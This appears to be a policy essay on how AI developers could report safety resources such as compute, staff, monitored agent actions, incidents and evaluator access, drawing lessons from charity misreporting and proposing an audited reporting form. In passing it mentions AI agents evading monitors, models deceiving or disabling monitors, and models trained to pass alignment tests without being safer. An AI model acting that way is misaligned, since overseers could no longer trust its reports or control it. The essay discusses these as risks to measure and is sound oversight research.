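| Question | A case that shows why it matters |
|---|---|
| Does someone else keep a record of the same fact, and does anyone compare the two? | In North Carolina, 44% of lobbying charities reported more lobbying to the state than to the IRS, and apparently nobody had compared the reports |
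| Who decides what belongs in the category? | An average hospital with $1 billion of expenses provides $19 million of community benefit or more than $110 million, depending on what counts |
| Is the unit physical or priced? | A charity valued a gift of simvastatin at more than 180 times its price overseas |
| Does the figure cover the whole group? | OpenAI's charity reported less than 0.2% of what the charity and its business spent together |
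| Is the figure recent, and does it cover a long enough period? | Form 990 data can be two years old, and Anthropic's safety share covered one week |
| What does the organisation gain or lose by the result? | Chinese firms relabelled other costs as research to get a tax cut |

The questions about records and categories matter most. A false salary on Form 990 would contradict the executive's wage form. But no official process compared telemarketers' reports with Form 990, and about 36% of the returns researchers checked seemed to omit or understate fundraising costs.

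Even with good records, someone must decide what belongs in each category. The job logs that Dean and Larsen propose would not establish which jobs were safety research, and SB 53 defines an incident so narrowly that it left out the attack on Hugging Face.

Developers also choose different things to measure. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how much the company's researchers use coding agents, how fast they contribute code and how many experiments they run. Anthropic estimated how much of its research Claude led. Readers cannot tell from these figures which company has automated more of its research.

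### Where the cases disagree

Audits probably work best when there is a clear rule to check, which would explain their mixed record with charities. Audited charities reported fewer thefts and were less likely to subtract telemarketers' fees from their donations. The rules plainly required charities to report those fees in full. Auditors also approved the accounts of charities that valued medicines at US prices, but the rules gave charities good grounds for using those prices. If nobody has defined safety research, an auditor can do little more than confirm that a developer followed its own definition.

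Studies of regulators have also had mixed results. One links stronger oversight to more accurate program figures, but Ling and Roberts found suspiciously steady ratios more often where state regulation was strict, perhaps because regulators were not looking for them. AI auditors should therefore vary their checks from year to year, even if the definitions stay the same.

Counting physical units worked well for truckloads of aid and hospital trainees. It would work less well for safety staff, because a developer can rename an existing team without hiring anyone. Counting people or chip-hours stops an organisation from choosing a flattering price, but the organisation can still classify them in whichever category makes it look best.

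### Rating seven measures

The table below applies four of the six questions to measures that AI developers could report. It omits the questions about reporting boundary and timing because those depend mostly on the reporting rules rather than the measure. The last two columns are judgements about how hard each figure would be to manipulate, first without an auditor and then with one who could see the developer's internal records.

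| Measure | Independent record | Category | Unit | Motive to distort | Unaudited | Audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | Suppliers' bills | Clear | Physical | Mixed | Hard | Very hard |
| Access for outside evaluators | Evaluators' own accounts | Fairly clear | Partly physical | Moderate | Fairly hard | Hard |
| Share of AI agents' actions monitored | None | Fairly clear | Physical | Strong | Easy | Fairly hard |
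| Safety share of compute | None | Disputed | Physical | Strong | Easy | Medium |
| Safety headcount | Payroll, for total staff only | Disputed | Physical | Strong | Easy | Medium |
| Incident counts | Victims' accounts, for some incidents | Partly set by law | Physical | Strong | Easy | Medium |
| Safety spending in dollars | Bills and payroll, for total spending only | Disputed | Priced | Strong | Very easy | Fairly easy |

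#### Total compute

Total compute is the hardest figure to distort, because some of the largest developers buy it from other companies. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. An auditor could therefore check their totals against the bills from their cloud providers. Checking Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory would be harder. Their chips belong to their parent companies, which also use chips for other work, so the auditor would need the parents' internal records.

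Some developers also rent chips to their competitors. State of AI's *Compute Index* lists 550,000 chips at Colossus 2 and names Google, Anthropic and Reflection as renters. The data centre is owned by SpaceX, the parent of the AI developer xAI. If SpaceX reported the chips it owned and its customers reported the chips they used, the same chips would be counted twice. Several charities could similarly count the same shipment of medicine. Requiring developers to report only the compute they use would prevent this double counting of chips.

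Elon Musk gave the figure of 550,000 in a September 2026 post. In its June share prospectus, SpaceX reported that it had brought 220,000 online. The company may well have installed the rest in three months, but readers cannot confirm that from a post. Independent researchers can estimate a developer's total, though Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) calls such estimates more tentative than Epoch's usual data.

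Developers have mixed motives for distorting their chip totals, because a large total may impress investors but attract regulators. A cap on capabilities research, however, would give them a strong reason to hide chips. Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

#### Access for outside evaluators

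A developer would have difficulty falsely claiming that evaluators spent three months in its offices, because the evaluators would contradict it. They can also report which systems they saw and which requests the developer refused.

The number of days evaluators spend with a developer is easy to confirm but is a poor measure of the quality of their access. METR's staff worked at Anthropic from August to October 2026, but Anthropic dropped their planned check of its safety share midway. A report that gave only the number of days they worked would have left this out. Developers should also report refused requests and redactions, and evaluators should confirm the list. Evaluators who hope to return may still be reluctant to complain.

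#### The share of agents' actions that is monitored

A developer can easily inflate the share of agent actions it reports as monitored by leaving some agents out of the total. Suppose its agents take 1 billion actions on its main coding platform, and monitors check 990 million of them. Other agents take 200 million actions on research machines that have no monitors. The developer could report 99%, but the share for all its agents is 82.5%.

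*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes estimating this share at OpenAI with access to the company's code, monitoring settings and about a dozen of its researchers and engineers. An auditor with that kind of access could look for missing agents, which is why the rating improves so much with an audit.

Coverage also differs from the share of actions that monitors flag. According to IT之家, monitoring at Anthropic flags one or two in every thousand agent activities for further review, but that rate does not show how many actions the monitors checked.

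#### Safety compute, staff and spending

The share of compute and the headcount get only a medium rating even with an audit, because no outside record shows the purpose of the work and some research serves both safety and capabilities.

According to Gan, the AI Futures Project has proposed minimum shares of compute for customers and for transparent safety research. With such minimums, a developer could gain by classifying capabilities work under either category.

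Dollar figures are easier to manipulate because the developer also chooses the prices. They can also rise while safety's share of spending falls. Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023. Suppose a developer's total spending grows fourfold in a year, from $2 billion to $8 billion, while its safety spending doubles from $100 million to $200 million. The developer could truthfully announce that it had doubled its safety budget, even though safety's share of spending had fallen from 5% to 2.5%.

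Even the total is harder to interpret in dollars than in chip-hours. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that Anthropic has $417 billion in future compute and infrastructure leases. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The larger figure probably includes contracts that are not leases.

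#### Incident counts

A low incident count can mean that a developer is careful or that it fails to notice what its models do.

| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that happened | 100 | 60 |
| Share that the developer detects | 20% | 90% |
| Incidents it can report | 20 | 54 |

Developer A looks safer, although it had more incidents. If it improved its monitoring and detected 80% of incidents the next year, its reported count would rise from 20 to 80 even if nothing else had changed. A regulator that punished the higher count would discourage developers from looking for problems. The rise in British charities' incident reports after the Oxfam scandal probably reflected better reporting more than worse conduct.

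Evaluators could estimate the detection rate by staging incidents without warning the monitoring team. If they staged 50 at Developer A and the team noticed 10, they could estimate that the 20 real incidents it reported were out of about 100. The estimate assumes that real incidents are as easy to notice as staged ones. An agent trying to avoid detection may be harder to catch, so the true number could be higher.

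The dispute over how many losses of control OpenAI disclosed shows that the definition of an incident matters too. An incident count is therefore most useful with a fixed definition, a detection rate and a description of each serious case.

### A one-page form

The form below shows how an invented developer, Calder AI, could report these figures. A regulator sets the definitions before the year begins. Compute is in millions of chip-hours, converted to the speed of one standard chip. Staff are counted as full-time equivalents, so two people who each work half the week count as one.

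**Annual resource report for 2026: Calder AI and every company in its group**

| Use | Staff, 2026 | Compute, 2026 | Compute, 2025, restated | Compute, 2025, as first reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | **3,000** | **2,000** | **1,000** | **1,000** |
| Serving customers | 800 | 700 | 400 | 400 |
| Capabilities research | 900 | 900 | 400 | 400 |
| Research for both capabilities and safety | 150 | 100 | 50 | 30 |
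| Safety research only | 90 | 60 | 40 | 60 |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 160 | 80 | 30 | 30 |
| Other research | 100 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| Sales, administration and other work | 800 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Idle chips | 0 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Compute against suppliers' bills | 1,500 million hours billed + 520 million on Calder's own chips − 20 million rented to others = 2,000 million |
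| Staff against payroll | 3,600 people employed during the year − 400 who left − 200 to adjust for part-time and part-year work = 3,000 |
| Classification of jobs | The auditor reclassified 500 random jobs and disagreed with Calder on 20 (4%) |
| Monitoring | Monitors checked 9 billion of 10 billion agent actions (90%) |
| Incidents | Calder found 42 and reported 5 to regulators; it also noticed 35 of 50 staged incidents (70%) |
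| Outside evaluators | Four people spent 150 days each at Calder, which refused 2 of their 12 requests and redacted 3 passages |

> This report covers every company in our group and all the compute we used, including compute we received free. We have not moved capabilities work to another category or another company to improve these figures. We restated 2025 because 20 million hours of safety research later helped us train a more capable model.
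>
> Signed by the chief executive and the head of safety, with the auditor's opinion attached

The form has no line for a single safety share, because readers can calculate one in several ways. Calder used 1,120 million hours for research in 2026. Safety research alone accounted for 5.4% of those hours, but the share rises to 14.3% if it includes research that served both safety and another purpose. If Calder had to publish one percentage, it would have good reason to choose the higher figure.

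Calder first reported using 60 million hours for safety research in both years. The restatement lowers the earlier figure to 40 million, so safety research now shows growth in 2026. It still fell as a share of all research, from 7.7% to 5.4%, because other research grew faster. Developers could use restatements to make growth look better, so the form keeps the original figures alongside the new ones.

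Readers can also compare a developer's safety compute with its number of safety researchers. Calder's 90 safety researchers used about 670,000 hours of compute each. If Calder relabelled 30 million hours of capabilities research as safety, safety's share of its compute would rise from 5.4% to 8%, and the average for each safety researcher would jump to 1 million hours. Larger experiments could also cause such a jump, but the auditor would know where to look. Young and colleagues made a similar check by comparing hospitals' spending on training with their number of trainees.

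The form leaves out safety spending in dollars because hours and staff counts are harder to distort. The auditor can compare reported compute with suppliers' bills to help look for hidden compute, as Lifland recommends.

Two executives sign because it is unclear whom penalties should target. In Chan and Zhang's experiment, the better target depended on whether managers took the job for the cause or for the money. AI executives may have both motives, so the law should allow penalties for the company and for anyone who knowingly signs a false statement.

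### Would evidence of risk be more useful?

Even an accurate form would not show whether Calder's models were dangerous. Two developers could each use 6% of their research compute for safety even if only one had a model that deceives its monitors. GAO made a similar point about charities' spending figures.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that people have begun to talk about verification too soon. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Companies therefore make claims about safety that are too general for anyone to confirm or disprove. She wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more concrete evidence about this risk, and to publish as much of it as possible. She expects three benefits:

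- Companies could learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to try them.
- Scientists outside the companies, who gain less from rapid progress, could help set safety standards.
- Readers could judge whether an evaluator had done a good job, so companies would find it harder to hire a lenient one.

This is a strong argument against treating a safety share as a measure of safety, but developers can distort evidence of risk too. Cotra points out that a company may have trained its models, perhaps unintentionally, to do well on alignment tests without making them any safer. Secrecy would also remain a problem. Cotra worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and she says METR's report described the methods but left out the prompts and code.

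Resource figures are still useful alongside such evidence. If evaluators find that a model can disable its monitors, readers will want to know whether the developer then assigned more people and chips to the problem. Resource figures are also necessary for enforcing a limit on capabilities research. If a government could require only one kind of report, the choice should depend on its purpose: evidence of risk for deciding whether a model is safe to release, or total compute for enforcing a limit. The safety share alone would be a poor basis for either.

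### Would securities filings work better?

Companies that sell shares to the US public file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Investors can sue over a materially false statement in the document that registers the shares, without having to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Charities face much less risk over false statements on Form 990, since donors rarely sue and the IRS examines very few returns.

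*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes disclosure rules for AI modeled on a 2023 SEC rule on cybersecurity. That rule requires listed companies to report an important incident within four business days and to describe every year how they manage cybersecurity risks. The paper says the rule seems to have made reports faster and easier to compare. The proposed AI rules would use standard data tags so that computers can compare companies.

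They also found that companies disclose little about AI risks without such a rule. They collected 7,856 AI-related reports of significant events that 1,741 companies filed between November 2022 and September 2025. An AI model classified about two-thirds of the reports as positive, and the reports rarely discussed risks or safety measures. Amazon filed only 14 of them and Microsoft 10. Companies were mostly announcing good news, much as charities choose which achievements to describe on Form 990.

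#### What investors need to know

Securities law requires companies to disclose "material" facts, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important. Investors and the public do not always care about the same facts. Suppose an AI agent damages a hospital's computers and the developer pays $2 million to repair them. That is about 0.01% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, which was $16.8 billion according to Mowshowitz. The incident might not matter to investors unless it led to lawsuits or new regulation, but it would matter a great deal to the hospital.

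Strauss and O'Reilly (2025), in *AI Isn’t a Superintelligence. It's a Market in Need of Disclosure*, accept this limit and write that corporate filings should cover the risks that come from competition for profit, not stories about a runaway superintelligence. This makes their proposal easier to fit into existing law, but it excludes the danger that many AI safety rules are meant to address. Courts consider both the size and the probability of a possible event when they decide what is material. A company might therefore have to disclose even a small chance of a catastrophe that would destroy it, but it would still not have to report its safety share.

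Partnership on AI's *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026), a draft from a nonprofit that works with AI companies and civil society groups, covers information that matters to the public as well as to investors, and includes the people, budget and time that a company assigns to managing AI's effects. But it creates no new duty to report. It warns that many of those effects do not lend themselves to numerical measurement and that figures often need an explanation to be useful. Its table of report types lists securities filings as a main source for investors and regulators but of limited use to safety researchers.

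#### What Anthropic's filing shows

Several AI developers now face securities rules. SpaceX went public in June 2026, Anthropic published its filing on 26 October, and OpenAI is likely to follow in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. Strauss and colleagues had worried that such companies could stay private indefinitely, because a 2012 law raised the shareholder threshold for mandatory reporting from 500 to 2,000 in most cases. They propose reversing that change so that companies could not avoid disclosure by raising money privately.

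Anthropic's filing has 94 pages of risks, according to Parekh. But Mowshowitz found that it mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly, and that it plays down both that danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He considers most of the text in such filings repetitive boilerplate. A company selling shares has a reason to sound like a normal business, and a long list of risks can protect it from lawsuits without telling readers which ones are serious.

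The filing also shows that an accurate financial figure can mislead. Anthropic reported a loss of about $80 billion for a period in which its cash flow was positive. Mowshowitz explains that the loss arose because Anthropic's shares had become more valuable, which increased the value of notes that investors could exchange for them. A reader who saw only the loss might think the company was running out of money.

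Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that neither the SEC nor any other regulator has judged whether the document is accurate or adequate. The pressure to be accurate comes instead from auditors, underwriters and the threat of lawsuits.

Securities law is probably most useful for adding penalties to a form that a safety regulator designs. Calder could attach its report to its yearly securities filing, and investors could sue if a false figure cost them money. The regulator would still need its own penalties, because a false safety share might not affect the stock price.

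### How AI developers differ from charities

Researchers found misreporting by charities through statistical patterns, but there are too few frontier developers for that method to work on them. However, a regulator could examine every developer every year, which the IRS cannot do with charities. AI reporting therefore has to depend on close inspection of each company.

Developers are also much richer than charities. They can afford audits that would bankrupt a small charity, but fines that would deter a charity may not deter them. California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation equals about 13 minutes of Anthropic's recent spending on compute. A fine set as a percentage of revenue, as in the EU, is more realistic.

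Most charities lose nothing if others see their accounts, but a developer's use of compute can reveal its plans. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) consider this problem for models that developers use inside their own companies. They want developers to disclose how much of their internal computing runs on such models, averaged over a month, and what share of changes to the training system a human expert reviews. They accept that some of this could show competitors that a new model is coming, so they suggest that developers publish summaries, delay sensitive details, or give those details only to regulators and trusted outsiders.

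Publishing the figures could also make competition worse. Charnock and colleagues warn that if one developer reported a large shift of compute towards its own research, others might feel they had to follow. They also hope that developers will compete to look responsible, but charities' competition over the program ratio is a reason for caution. Although developers competing over safety shares might do more safety research, some would probably just count more of their work as safety.

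Delaying publication would make the figures less useful to everyone, not only competitors. A reasonable compromise would be for Calder to give its auditor and regulator every figure each quarter and publish total compute at the same time. It could publish the breakdown six months later, when competitors could learn less from it about Calder's next model. The regulator could still act on the full figures immediately.
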